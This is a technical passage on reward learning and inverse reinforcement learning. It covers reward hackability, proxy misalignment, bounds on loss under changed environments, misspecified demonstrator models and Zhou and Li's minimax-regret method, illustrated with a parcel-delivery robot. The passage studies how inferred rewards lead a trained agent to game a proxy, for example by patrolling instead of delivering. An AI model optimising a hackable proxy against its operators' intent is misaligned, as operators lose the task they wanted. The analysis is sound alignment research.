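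Unlike alignment, unhackability requires a true reward for comparison, and it is symmetric in the two rewards. Neither property implies the other. Suppose r4 is the true reward and the operator accepts any policy that gets at least 10 under it. The reward with w = 10 ranks Shortcut and Patrol equally but reverses no pair, so it is unhackable with respect to r4 but still misaligned. The reward r6 is aligned but hackable, because it ranks Shortcut above Expert, while r4 ranks Expert above Shortcut. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to every reward, because it never ranks one policy strictly above another.

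If a learner can use any policy, including randomised ones, unhackability becomes extremely demanding. Skalse and colleagues proved that two unhackable rewards must then rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same utility. The argument is simplest for a learner that can choose a policy at random at the start of each run and keep to it:

1. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and another that is worst under both. Follow the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, utility rises steadily under both rewards.
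2. Any other policy π has the same utility as one of these mixtures under the first reward, say at λ = α, and the same utility as one of them under the second, at λ = β.
3. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats π under one reward and loses to π under the other, so the rewards are hackable.
4. Unhackable rewards must therefore have α = β for every policy, which means that they rank all policies identically.

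Policies without memory can't depend on the result of an initial coin toss, so Skalse and colleagues use a different proof for them. The result also holds if we consider only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for a finite set of policies with at least two different occupancy measures, every reward has a non-constant partner that is unhackable with respect to it but ranks the policies differently. One way to find such a partner is to turn the reward arrow until two policies first tie, as Shortcut and Patrol do when w falls to 10.

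They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to learn a policy in a controlled setting and validating that policy before deployment. They also describe their definition as arguably too strict, because a hackable pair of rewards may never cause a problem if training never reaches the policies on which the two disagree. They suggest ignoring disagreements that lower true utility by less than some ε.

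*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a weaker test than that of Skalse and colleagues, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes it as less strict. The test considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward for a given reference policy, and calls such a proxy hackable if its optimal policy has lower true utility than the reference policy. With Expert as the reference policy, r3 can't be hackable under this test, because its optimal policy is Expert. The test suits a designer who will deploy the optimal policy in the environment where it was trained, but it doesn't detect that r3 ranks Patrol above Shortcut.

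Low regret can't replace alignment because it describes one policy under a given reward, while alignment depends on how a reward scores many policies. The optimal policy under r3 has zero regret under r1, r3 and r4, yet r3 is misaligned. Conversely, a robot trained on r1 may take the shortcut, because r1 scores the shortcut and Expert equally. If the demonstrator's true reward is r3, this policy has a regret of 8 out of a possible 13, even though it delivers every parcel.

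## Why a reward that fits can fail the task

In the original warehouse, r3's misalignment does no harm as long as training finds the best policy, because that policy is Expert. The misalignment does harm when the robot works in a changed warehouse, the recordings leave out an important situation, or the algorithm is based on a wrong assumption about how the expert chose.

### When the path is blocked

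Consider again the pallet that blocks the marked path. It rules out Expert but leaves Shortcut, Patrol and Idle. An engineer retrains the robot on one of the rewards that fit the old recordings:

| | Shortcut | Patrol | Idle | Best remaining policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Shortcut |
| r3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Patrol |
| r4 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Shortcut |

A robot retrained on r3 never delivers anything. More recordings from the unblocked warehouse would not have prevented this, because none would show how Shortcut compares with Patrol. Every delivery weight from 2 to just below 10 path steps fits those recordings perfectly and produces a robot that patrols. A recording of the expert taking the shortcut around the pallet would rule out all these weights, which is why some methods use demonstrations from several environments.

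A reward can even rank every policy correctly in the old environment and still fail in a new one, because of the redistribution over next states that Skalse and Abate analysed. In the slippery-floor example, moving forward skids with probability 0.2 and the correct average reward is 4. A reward of −204 for arriving and 836 for skidding gives this average, since 0.8 × (−204) + 0.2 × 836 = 4. If the floor dries a little and the chance of skidding falls to 0.1, the average drops to −100.

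Demonstrations on the old floor can't rule this reward out, however many we collect. If an action's transition probabilities change at all, then for any number we choose, some reward keeps the old average and has that number as its new average. Limiting the size of the rewards limits the possible new averages. With rewards between −10 and 10, the new average in this example must lie between 3.25 and 5.75.

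### How much a changed environment can cost

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, derived an upper limit on the loss. Their learner uses a form of maximum-entropy IRL. It knows which states the expert visited but not which actions the expert took, and it looks for a policy that visits each state equally often. The distance between two environments is

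$$d(T,T')=\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|T(s'\mid s,a)-T'(s'\mid s,a)\big|$$

where T and T′ are their transition probabilities. It runs from 0 to 2.

Let π₁ be the policy learned from an optimal expert in the learner's own environment, and π₂ the policy learned from an optimal expert in a different one. If the true reward r depends only on the state and its absolute value never exceeds R, then in the learner's environment

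$$\big|U_r(\pi_1)-U_r(\pi_2)\big|\le\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;d(T_L,T_E)$$

where L and E mark the learner's and the expert's environments. A learner that visits states exactly as often as its expert earns exactly what that expert earned. The loss is therefore the difference between the best utilities available in the two environments, and this difference is small if the transition probabilities are similar.

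Viano and colleagues also give an example in which a loss does occur, which an upper limit alone doesn't show. In warehouse terms, a robot can drive to a platform, where each step gives a reward of 1, or into a ditch, where each step gives −1. The expert always heads for the platform, but its floor is wet and it slides into the ditch on 10% of runs. The learner's floor is dry, so to match the expert's record it deliberately drives into the ditch on 10% of runs. With γ = 0.9, its utility is 7.2 instead of the 9 it would get by always driving to the platform.

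The bound allows a loss of 18 here, ten times the actual loss of 1.8. The actual loss matches the bound only in its dependence on d. It grows with 1/(1 − γ), while the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)². Viano and colleagues nevertheless call the bound tight based on this example.

The inferred reward is also better than the learned policy. It still ranks the platform above the ditch, so a robot that maximised it would never choose the ditch. The reward ranks the ditch higher only if the expert slides into it on more than half of the runs. The learner, whose model leaves out the wet floor, then infers that the expert prefers the ditch.

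The bound is useful only if d is below 2(1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.22 for γ = 0.9 and 0.02 for γ = 0.99, because two policies' utilities can never differ by more than 2R/(1 − γ) anyway. The pallet completely changes the result of one move, so d = 2. The theorem also doesn't apply to the pallet, because it assumes that the learner can reproduce the expert's state visits, and no policy can drive through a pallet. Viano and colleagues test whether a policy can reproduce those visits by checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution. However, a solution may contain negative "probabilities", so passing the test doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists.

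Another of their theorems is closer to the engineer's situation. It covers a reward inferred in one environment and then reused to train a policy in another. In the simplest case, the limit on the loss is

$$\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\gamma\,d+\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\sqrt d\right)$$

where κ depends on the learned reward's size and the number of actions. The square root makes this limit much weaker for small changes. With γ = 0.9, four actions and rewards between 0 and 1, it is informative only if d is below about 0.00001.

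### Too few demonstrations

Zhou and Li argue that a handful of demonstrations can produce the same kind of loss. Their Proposition 3 considers demonstrations with m state-action pairs, all showing optimal actions. If $r_E$ is the expert's reward, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy and $\pi_{r^*}$ the policy trained on the inferred reward, the proposition states that

$$\big|U_{r_E}(\pi_E)-U_{r_E}(\pi_{r^*})\big|\le\frac{2\gamma R\,d}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad P(d\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

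for values of ε above a certain minimum. Here d is half the distance that Viano and colleagues use. The proof treats the transition frequencies in the recordings as if they were the transition probabilities of a different environment, and then applies the bound for changed environments.

The two inequalities can't prove Zhou and Li's claim that a few trajectories can lead to a large regret with high probability, because both limit the loss from above and a loss of zero satisfies them. If the formula were correct, it would be reassuring, because with 100 state-action pairs the probability that d reaches 0.2 would be below 0.1%.

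The proof doesn't establish the formula either. It yields $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2/m}$, not $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Since ε is at most 1, the derived bound exceeds 1 when m is 3 or more, so it doesn't limit the probability. It also gets weaker as the amount of data grows.

Another step wrongly sets the expected size of the errors in the estimated probabilities to zero because the estimates are unbiased. Unbiased estimates are right only on average, so individual estimates can still be off. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with probability 1/2. After one observation, the estimate is 100% for one state and 0% for the other, so each probability is off by 1/2. After two observations, the average error is still 1/4.

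The proposition also leaves out reward ambiguity. Nothing is random in the parcel robot's warehouse, so one recording reveals the exact transition probabilities of every move it contains. Then d = 0, and by the formula there is no loss. Yet a constant reward also fits the recording, and a robot trained on that reward may never move. The bound for changed environments avoids this problem by assuming that the learner reproduces the expert's state visits, but not every reward that fits makes the learner do so.

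The worry about small samples is still justified, for a simpler reason. Suppose the lift is out of order on 5% of days, and on those days the robot can either wait or leave the parcel at reception. Ten recordings from ten different days miss this situation with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Suppose also that one operator accepts only waiting and another accepts only reception. If the lift works on all ten days, both produce the same recordings, so any algorithm will choose the wrong reward at least half the time for at least one of them. That operator's chance of getting a reward that fits the recordings perfectly but fails the task whenever the lift is out of order is therefore at least about 30%.

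With 100 recordings, the chance that none of them shows a broken lift drops to 0.6%. In the same building, the mistake affects only the 5% of days when the lift is broken. If the engineer uses the reward in a building where the lift never works, the mistake affects every run.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

To infer a reward from demonstrations, an algorithm has to assume something about how rewards lead to behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, the wrong reward can fit the demonstrations better than the right one.

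Suppose the operator who made the recordings couldn't take the shortcut because they had no key to the open floor. A maximum-entropy algorithm that doesn't know this treats every recording as a decision against the shortcut. This is how r3 gained its 600-fold advantage over r4 from 20 recordings of Expert. If we remove Shortcut from the options, the same recordings are about 2.6 times as probable under r4 as under r3. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, which found that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic.

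The recorded data may also lack information that the expert had. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of medical records that omit something the clinician knew at the time, in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A nearly optimal decision then looks poor, and the inferred reward may be misleading. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal.

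Some modelling errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions for this, covering each of the standard models. The Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are more probable, illustrates the idea. Solving its formula for the value of an action gives

$$Q^*(s,a)=\tfrac1\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+c(s)$$

where c(s) is the same for every action in a state. The inferred best action in each state is therefore whichever action the demonstrator takes most often. If that really is the best action, the inferred reward has the right optimal policy, however badly the model describes the demonstrator's mistakes.

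A reward can make the right policy optimal and still be misaligned. Suppose an absent-minded operator follows Expert on 90% of runs, drives past the delivery point and ends up patrolling on 9%, and takes the shortcut on 1%. A maximum-entropy algorithm treats more frequent runs as better and infers a reward of about 3.4 per delivery and 0.56 per path step, which makes a delivery worth about six path steps. Expert is still the best policy, but Patrol ranks above Shortcut, as it does under r3, because the operator forgot to stop more often than they took the shortcut.

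In other cases, even the optimal policy for the learned reward fails the task. Suppose an impatient demonstrator, whose discount factor is 0.5, has to choose between 1 point after two steps and 3 points after six. The nearer reward is worth 0.25 to them and the farther one about 0.05, so they take the nearer one. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the farther reward is at most about 1.5 points. A robot trained on that estimate also takes the nearer reward, although at a discount factor of 0.9 the true 3 points are worth about twice as much.

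Chan, Critch and Dragan describe a similar case in *Human irrationality* (2021), in which a demonstrator looks only a few steps ahead and doesn't notice the better reward. In their simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

### Do small modelling errors stay small?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one pessimistic and one optimistic result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and compare the assumed model with the demonstrator's actual behaviour using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

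The pessimistic theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. For any recordings and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The algorithm sees a single choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is about 1. But θ is actually close to 0, and the person hugely overrates numbers within a tiny distance of 1. Because this interval is so narrow, the quirk barely affects the person's overall behaviour, and the person would almost never make the choice that misled the algorithm. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the example is adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice.

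Their optimistic theorem requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in θ, which means that it curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Roughly, this prevents an action from losing appeal as a reward parameter increases and then regaining it. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac2c\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

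where θ\* and π\* are the true parameters and behaviour, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred value and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model. The published proof has a gap. It evaluates one term as if the demonstrations came from the inferred reward, although they come from the true one, and then drops the term. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound:

1. The algorithm minimises the average of $-\log\tilde\pi$ over the demonstrations. For any θ, this loss equals the entropy of the true behaviour plus the KL divergence between the true behaviour and the model at θ.
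2. The loss is lowest at $\tilde\theta$, and it curves upward by at least c, so at θ\* it is higher by at least $\tfrac c2\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$.
3. The loss at $\tilde\theta$ can't be below the entropy. The loss at θ\* exceeds the entropy by exactly the KL divergence in the theorem.
4. The squared error is therefore at most 2/c times that divergence.

This version requires only the assumed model to be concave, not the demonstrator's actual behaviour. An engineer can check this condition because they choose the model.

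But c can be very small. Suppose the parcel algorithm is given the reward for a path step, 0.1, and has to infer the reward for a delivery. Under r4, a maximum-entropy demonstrator fails to deliver on only about one run in 19,000, so raising the delivery reward hardly changes the probabilities of the runs. 2/c is therefore at least 38,000, and even a tiny modelling error could cause a large error in the inferred reward.

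A reward with only a small error in its parameters can also be misaligned. For example, a delivery reward of 9.9 per path step is misaligned, while one of 10.1 is aligned. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small differences between rewards, so they do not guarantee how well a robot trained on the inferred reward will perform.

Their experiments were more encouraging. They simulated demonstrators who were impatient, underestimated randomness or were still learning. They also collected runs of a moon-landing game from ten people, many of whom misjudged gravity and crashed. As the assumed model came closer to the demonstrators' behaviour, the error in the inferred reward shrank without sudden jumps. However, each experiment had only one unknown parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, so we can't conclude much from the results about rewards with thousands of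 parameters.

Newer work relaxes some assumptions about the expert. Villin and colleagues allow the expert to be slightly mistaken about the objective, and measure the mistake by the most utility the expert loses from it in any of the environments considered. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed.

More data do not correct a wrong model of the agent's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward implied by a wrong model is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. The paper's error bounds cover errors in estimating the policy and its values, but they assume that the behavioural model is correct.

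### Why simplicity cannot separate goals from mistakes

Instead of assuming a model of the demonstrator, an algorithm could try to learn the model and the reward together and prefer the simplest combination that explains the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue against this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split an explanation into a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. For the parcel expert, three absurd explanations reproduce every action exactly:

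- The expert is perfectly rational and wants only to take the actions that Expert takes.
- The expert is perfectly irrational, always does the worst possible thing, and wants to avoid those actions.
- The expert has no goals and follows Expert whatever the reward is.

Each absurd explanation consists of a description of the policy and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation, which describes the expert's real goals and biases, also has to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The absurd explanations are therefore at most a fixed amount longer than the sensible one. Observing the expert in more situations doesn't help, because all three explanations match whatever the expert does.

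The fixed amount depends on the language in which we write the explanations, and a sensible explanation could still be the shortest by a small margin. But simplicity alone gives no reason to expect this.

We can rule out some of these explanations by adding assumptions. If we assume that people achieve their goals more often than they would by chance, we can discard the second and third. If we also restrict the reward to deliveries and path steps, we can discard the first, because no combination of these can reward an action just because the expert took it. We still can't tell whether the absent-minded operator patrols out of forgetfulness or because path steps are rewarded, so we also need to know which mistakes people tend to make. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from demonstrations on similar tasks, but according to Hong and colleagues, they concluded that this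 is difficult without prior knowledge.

With restricted rewards, a bias can at least show up as a poor fit. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tests this by fitting the reward, the discount factor and two kinds of randomness to 100 simulated drives by a driver with limited attention. Even the best fit didn't capture the driver's behaviour. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behaviour by imperfect memory and infers the details of the memory limits from what the person does. It assumes that both the person and the algorithm know how the environment works, and its memory model is probably too simple for realistic, sophisticated agents.

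## Choosing a policy by its worst regret over many candidate rewards

If an algorithm infers a single reward and that reward is misaligned, nothing later in training corrects the mistake. Zhou and Li propose keeping every reward that fits the demonstrations reasonably well, then looking for one policy that does well under all of them. They treat the demonstrations as weak evidence that narrows down the possible rewards but doesn't single one out.

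### The proposal step by step

1. Choose a class of reward functions and a tolerance δ.
2. Measure how well each reward r fits. In the simplest version, the fit is $J(r)=U_r(E)-\max_\pi U_r(\pi)$, the negative of the expert's regret.
3. Keep every reward whose fit is at least δ. These rewards form the candidate set, $R_{E,\delta}=\{r: J(r)\ge\delta\}$.
4. For each policy, find its largest regret under any reward in the candidate set.
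5. Choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The last two steps amount to

$$\pi_P=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r\in R_{E,\delta}}\text{Regret}(\pi,r)$$

With δ = −0.5, the candidate set contains every reward under which the expert's regret is at most 0.5. Lazzati and colleagues get the same set with a threshold of Δ = 0.5. (In their conference slides, Zhou and Li write the condition as J ≤ δ, which works if J is a loss, so that lower values mean a better fit.)

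This method is called minimax regret. Zhou and Li describe it as a contest between a "protagonist" policy and a search for the reward under which that policy's regret is largest. Regret is how far the protagonist falls short of an "antagonist", the best policy under that reward. Zhou and Li credit the setup to a 2020 paper by Dennis and colleagues on unsupervised environment design, and apply it to rewards instead of environments. Their training algorithm, PAGAR, approximates the contest with neural networks.

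For the parcel robot, suppose the class contains only r1 to r4. With δ = 0, the candidate set is r1, r3 and r4, and the regrets are:

| | Expert | Shortcut | Patrol | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| r3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| r4 | 0 | 0.8 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| **Worst regret** | 0 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

The Expert policy has the lowest worst regret, zero, and is therefore chosen. This is no better than copying the recordings, so the proposal is more useful when the robot can't do what the expert did.

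An advantage of regret over utility is that it doesn't change when a reward gives every policy the same bonus. If r3 also gave 100 points for switching the robot on, every utility under r3 would rise by 100, but the regrets would stay the same. Zhou and Li prove that the minimax choice doesn't change if we subtract from the utilities any amount that depends only on the reward. Multiplying a reward by a constant does change its regrets, however.

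### A guarantee based on rank

Zhou and Li's first theorem doesn't mention regret. It applies to a finite set of policies and measures performance by rank. Let $N_r(\pi)$ be the number of policies with at least as much utility as π under r, including π itself. For a whole number k, the candidate set is

$$R_{E,k}=\{r:\ N_r(\pi_E)\le k\}$$

Theorem 1 applies when the expert's policy is acceptable, the class contains an aligned reward, and k is large enough for at least one aligned reward to enter the candidate set. Under these conditions, if n is the number of acceptable policies, any policy π\* with $N_r(\pi^*)<n$ under every candidate reward is acceptable, and such a policy exists if k < n.

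The proof is short:

1. By assumption, the candidate set contains an aligned reward. Call it r⁺.
2. Suppose π\* is unacceptable. Under r⁺, all n acceptable policies have higher utility than π\*, so $N_{r^+}(\pi^*)$ is at least n + 1.
3. This contradicts the requirement that $N_{r^+}(\pi^*)$ be less than n, so π\* is acceptable.
4. If k < n, then $N_r(\pi_E)\le k<n$ under every candidate reward, so the expert's own policy meets the requirement.

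With k = 1, the parcel robot's candidate set contains r3 and r4. r1 stays out because Shortcut ties with Expert, and r2 stays out because Patrol beats Expert. The ranks are:

| | Expert | Shortcut | Patrol | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N under r3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| N under r4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Two policies are acceptable, so a policy passes the theorem's test only if its count is below 2 under both rewards, and only Expert does. The algorithm can apply this test without being given the information that r4 is the aligned reward and r3 is not. The test is sufficient but not necessary, since Shortcut also delivers the parcel but fails it.

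Zhou and Li remark that if the expert's reward is aligned and the expert is optimal under that reward alone, then the smallest suitable k is 0 and the candidate set contains only the expert's reward. This doesn't fit the definition above, because the count includes the expert, so it is never below 1 and the candidate set for k = 0 is empty. The remark makes sense if we count only the policies that strictly beat the expert. The theorem still holds with that count, since all n acceptable policies strictly beat any unacceptable one under r⁺.

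The second half of the theorem is less helpful than it looks, because the policy it guarantees is the expert's own. The first half is more useful because it could certify a policy that differs from the expert's, but applying it requires knowing how many policies are acceptable. Counting policies also stops working once the robot can randomise, because infinitely many mixtures can then rank above a policy that is only slightly worse than optimal. Zhou and Li therefore replace k with the tolerance δ.

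### Weak and strong acceptance

Theorems 2 and 3 give conditions under which the minimax policy accomplishes the task. They use the thresholds introduced with alignment. The lower threshold $\underline U_r$ is the lowest utility of any acceptable policy, and the upper threshold $\overline U_r$ also reflects the task's order.

Weak acceptance means the policy reaches the lower threshold under every aligned reward in the candidate set. Such a policy is acceptable by the definition of alignment. Strong acceptance means the policy also reaches the upper threshold under each of these rewards.

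For an aligned reward r, the theorems compare two gaps:

$$T_r=\max_\pi U_r(\pi)-\overline U_r,\qquad M_r=\overline U_r-\underline U_r$$

$T_r$ is the distance from the highest utility down to the upper threshold, and $M_r$ is the distance between the thresholds.

Theorem 2 guarantees weak acceptance if all of these premises hold:

- The candidate set contains at least one aligned reward.
- The largest $T_r$ among the aligned candidates is smaller than the smallest $M_r$ among them. Together with the first premise, this is the paper's condition (1).
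- For every aligned candidate, $L_rW_E-\delta\le T_r$.
- For every misaligned candidate, $L_rW_E-\delta$ is smaller than the smallest $M_r$ among the aligned candidates. The last two premises form condition (2).

The product $L_rW_E$ accounts for the possibility that no available policy reproduces the recordings exactly. $W_E$ is the Wasserstein distance between the recordings and the policy closest to them. A Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to rearrange one probability distribution over runs into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Calculating it therefore requires a measure of how far apart two runs are. $L_r$, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest change in total reward per unit of that distance. If $W_E = 0.9$ and $L_r = 1$, the closest policy's utility is within 0.9 of the recordings' utility.

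The proof of Theorem 2 uses this closest policy as a benchmark:

1. Under any candidate reward, the closest policy has at most $L_rW_E$ less utility than the recordings.
2. The best policy has at most −δ more utility than the recordings, or the reward would not be in the candidate set. The closest policy's regret is therefore at most $L_rW_E-\delta$. With the numbers above and δ = −0.5, this is 1.4.
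3. By the premises, this regret is at most $T_r$ under an aligned reward and smaller than the smallest $M_r$ under a misaligned one. Since every $T_r$ is also smaller than the smallest $M_r$, so is the closest policy's worst regret.
4. The minimax policy's worst regret can't be larger than the closest policy's.
5. A policy below the lower threshold of some aligned reward has a regret of more than $T_r+M_r$ under that reward, which is more than the smallest $M_r$. The minimax policy therefore can't be below any of these thresholds.

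Theorem 3 guarantees strong acceptance. It keeps condition (1) but requires that, for every candidate reward, aligned or not, $L_rW_E-\delta$ be at most the smallest $T_r$. The closest policy and the minimax policy then both have a worst regret of at most the smallest $T_r$. Under each aligned reward, the minimax policy's utility is therefore within $T_r$ of the highest utility, so it is at or above the upper threshold.

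This argument doesn't use the comparison between $T_r$ and $M_r$, so Theorem 3 holds without it as long as the candidate set contains an aligned reward. If some available policy reproduces the recordings exactly, then $W_E = 0$ and the premises of Theorem 2 imply those of Theorem 3. Theorem 2 therefore covers cases that Theorem 3 doesn't only when the learner can't fully match the recordings.

### Testing the conditions on the parcel rewards

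With δ = 0, the candidate set contains two aligned rewards, r1 and r4:

| | r1 | r4 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 10 | 10.8 |
| Upper threshold | 10 | 10.8 |
| Lower threshold | 10 | 10 |
| $T_r$ | 0 | 0 |
| $M_r$ | 0 | 0.8 |

Condition (1) requires the largest $T_r$ to be smaller than the smallest $M_r$. Here both are 0, so the condition fails, even though Expert is the minimax choice and delivers every parcel. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Theorem 3 without condition (1) covers this case, because $L_rW_E-\delta = 0$ is no larger than the smallest $T_r$, which is also 0.

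Condition (1) fails because of r1, even though r1 matches the operator's ranking exactly. Without r1, the condition becomes 0 < 0.8, which holds. Any reward that gives all acceptable policies the same utility has $M_r$ = 0, so one such reward in the candidate set is enough to make the condition fail.

Zhou and Li expect condition (1) to hold more easily for tasks with a binary outcome, such as reaching a place while avoiding obstacles. Whether it does depends on how the operator judges policies. Suppose the robot can mix its four policies and the operator accepts any mixture that delivers on at least 90% of runs. Then r1 has a lower threshold of 9 and an upper threshold of 10. Because r1 is the only aligned reward of the three, condition (1) becomes 0 < 1, which holds. Condition (2) still rules out a loose tolerance, because $T_r$ is 0 under r1 and −δ can't exceed it.

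Demonstrations alone are not enough to check any of these conditions, because the thresholds depend on which policies are acceptable. Zhou and Li argue that it is reasonable to assume the expert's policy has low regret across the candidate set. The expert's regret is low by construction if the learner can follow the expert's policy, since it is at most −δ under any candidate. The assumption is more doubtful when the environment has changed.

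### A maximum that should be a minimum

In the appendix, Proposition 5 is the general result behind Theorem 3. As printed, it requires some policy whose regret under every reward is smaller than the largest $T_r$. This is not enough. Suppose three routes deliver the parcel and the operator prefers Best to Good and Good to Slow. A fourth policy, Fail, is unacceptable. Two rewards, a and b, give these utilities:

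| | Best | Good | Slow | Fail | Upper threshold | $T_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| b | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both rewards are aligned. $M_r$ is 7 under a and 9 under b, so condition (1) holds. Good has a regret of 0 under a and 1 under b. Both regrets are below 2, the largest $T_r$, so the printed premise also holds. If the robot has to pick one route, Good is the minimax choice, because its worst regret is 1 and Best's is 2. But Good gets 9 under b, below the upper threshold of 10, so strong acceptance fails.

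The proof works if the regret is at most the smallest $T_r$. Theorem 3 and the corresponding theorem in Zhou and Li's earlier preprint both have the minimum in the right place. The error is probably a misprint, and it doesn't affect Theorem 3.

### How the tolerance changes the choice

Lowering δ to −2 adds r2 to the parcel robot's candidate set, and Patrol is the best policy under r2. If the robot has to choose a single policy, Expert is still the best choice because its worst regret is 2, compared with 10 for both Shortcut and Patrol and 13 for Idle.

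A robot that can mix policies does slightly better by hedging. If it patrols on a fraction p of its runs and follows Expert on the rest, its regret is 10p under r1 and 2(1 − p) under r2. The regrets under r3 and r4 are never larger than the regret under r1. The worst regret is smallest where the two lines cross:

$$10p=2(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac16,\qquad\text{worst regret}=\tfrac{10}{6}=\tfrac53$$

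No other mixture has a lower worst regret. With weights of 1/6 on r1 and 5/6 on r2, the average regret is 5/3 for Expert and Patrol, 8.3 for Shortcut and 10 for Idle. Every mixture therefore has an average regret of at least 5/3, and its worst regret can't be below its average. Under this weighting, a delivery is worth exactly two path steps, the value at which Expert and Patrol tie.

The minimax robot now fails to deliver on one run in six, although all the demonstrations show deliveries. An operator who requires a 90% delivery rate would reject it. With r2 excluded, the minimax choice is Expert on every run, so the looser tolerance that admitted r2 made the policy worse.

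Whether a looser tolerance does harm depends on which policies score well under the rewards it adds. Suppose the class also contains r6, the aligned reward that slightly penalises path steps. It enters the set at δ = −0.8. If r2 is still excluded, the best mixture follows Expert on 10/11 of runs and Shortcut on 1/11, with a worst regret of 8/11. Both policies deliver, so the operator loses nothing by mixing them.

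Zhou and Li also show that the minimax policy maximises a weighted combination of utilities under the candidate rewards. They let the weights depend on the policy and choose them so that, for policies no other policy dominates, the combination equals a constant minus the worst regret. This result restates the objective, so it isn't separate evidence that the policy suits the task. A more practical result is that worst regret is a convex function of the policy, so if the regrets could be calculated exactly, a search over mixtures would not get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

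### When the expert's route is gone

The blocked path is a better test of the proposal because the robot can no longer copy the expert. The fit J(r) now compares the old recordings with the best policy still available, so it can be positive. It is 3 for r3, 0.8 for r4, 0 for r1 and −2 for r2.

| Tolerance δ | Candidate rewards | Best single policy | Best mixture delivers on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8, up to 3 | r3 | Patrol | 0% of runs |
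| Above 0, up to 0.8 | r3, r4 | Shortcut | 64% |
| Above −2, up to 0 | r1, r3, r4 | Shortcut | 67% |
| −2 or below | All four | Shortcut and Patrol tie | 50% |

At the strictest setting, the candidate set contains only the best-fitting reward, and the robot patrols, just as it did when the engineer retrained it on r3. Relaxing the tolerance adds r4 and then r1, under which patrolling is a serious mistake. A robot restricted to single policies then takes the shortcut and delivers every parcel, which is better than using r3 alone. A robot that can mix policies still patrols on about a third of its runs, because r3 remains a candidate.

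The improvement also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying r3 by 3 gives 15 points per delivery and 3 per path step. The scaled reward ranks all policies as before and still fits the recordings perfectly, but Shortcut's regret under it triples to 15. If we replace r3 with this reward in the candidate set and leave r1 and r4 unchanged, Shortcut's worst regret is 15 and Patrol's is 10, so Patrol becomes the best single policy.

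The problem gets worse if the class contains every positive multiple of its rewards. In the blocked warehouse with δ = 0, large multiples of r3 make Shortcut's regret as large as we like, and large multiples of r1 do the same for Patrol. Every policy has unlimited worst regret, so the rule can't choose between them. In the original warehouse, the rule picks Expert whatever the tolerance, because every other policy loses something under r3 and a large enough multiple turns this into a huge regret. Minimax regret therefore needs a limit on the size of the rewards to do anything other than copy the expert. The engineer sets this limit when choosing the reward class, and neither the task nor the demonstrations determine it.

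### An example where a loose tolerance works

Zhou and Li give an example in which the best-fitting reward fails and the minimax policy succeeds. The robot makes one real decision, at a starting state s₀. Action a₁ leads to s₆. Action a₂ leads to s₂, from which the robot sometimes goes on to s₆. The task, described earlier, is to visit s₂ and s₆ within five steps, each with a probability of at least 1/2.

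Let p be the probability of choosing a₂. The robot visits s₂ with probability p, so p must be at least 1/2. On each visit to s₂, the robot has a 1/5 chance of moving to s₆ and a 1/5 chance of staying for another try. The 2024 appendix counts up to three tries, which gives

$$P(s_6\mid a_2)=\tfrac15+\tfrac1{25}+\tfrac1{125}=\tfrac{31}{125}=0.248$$

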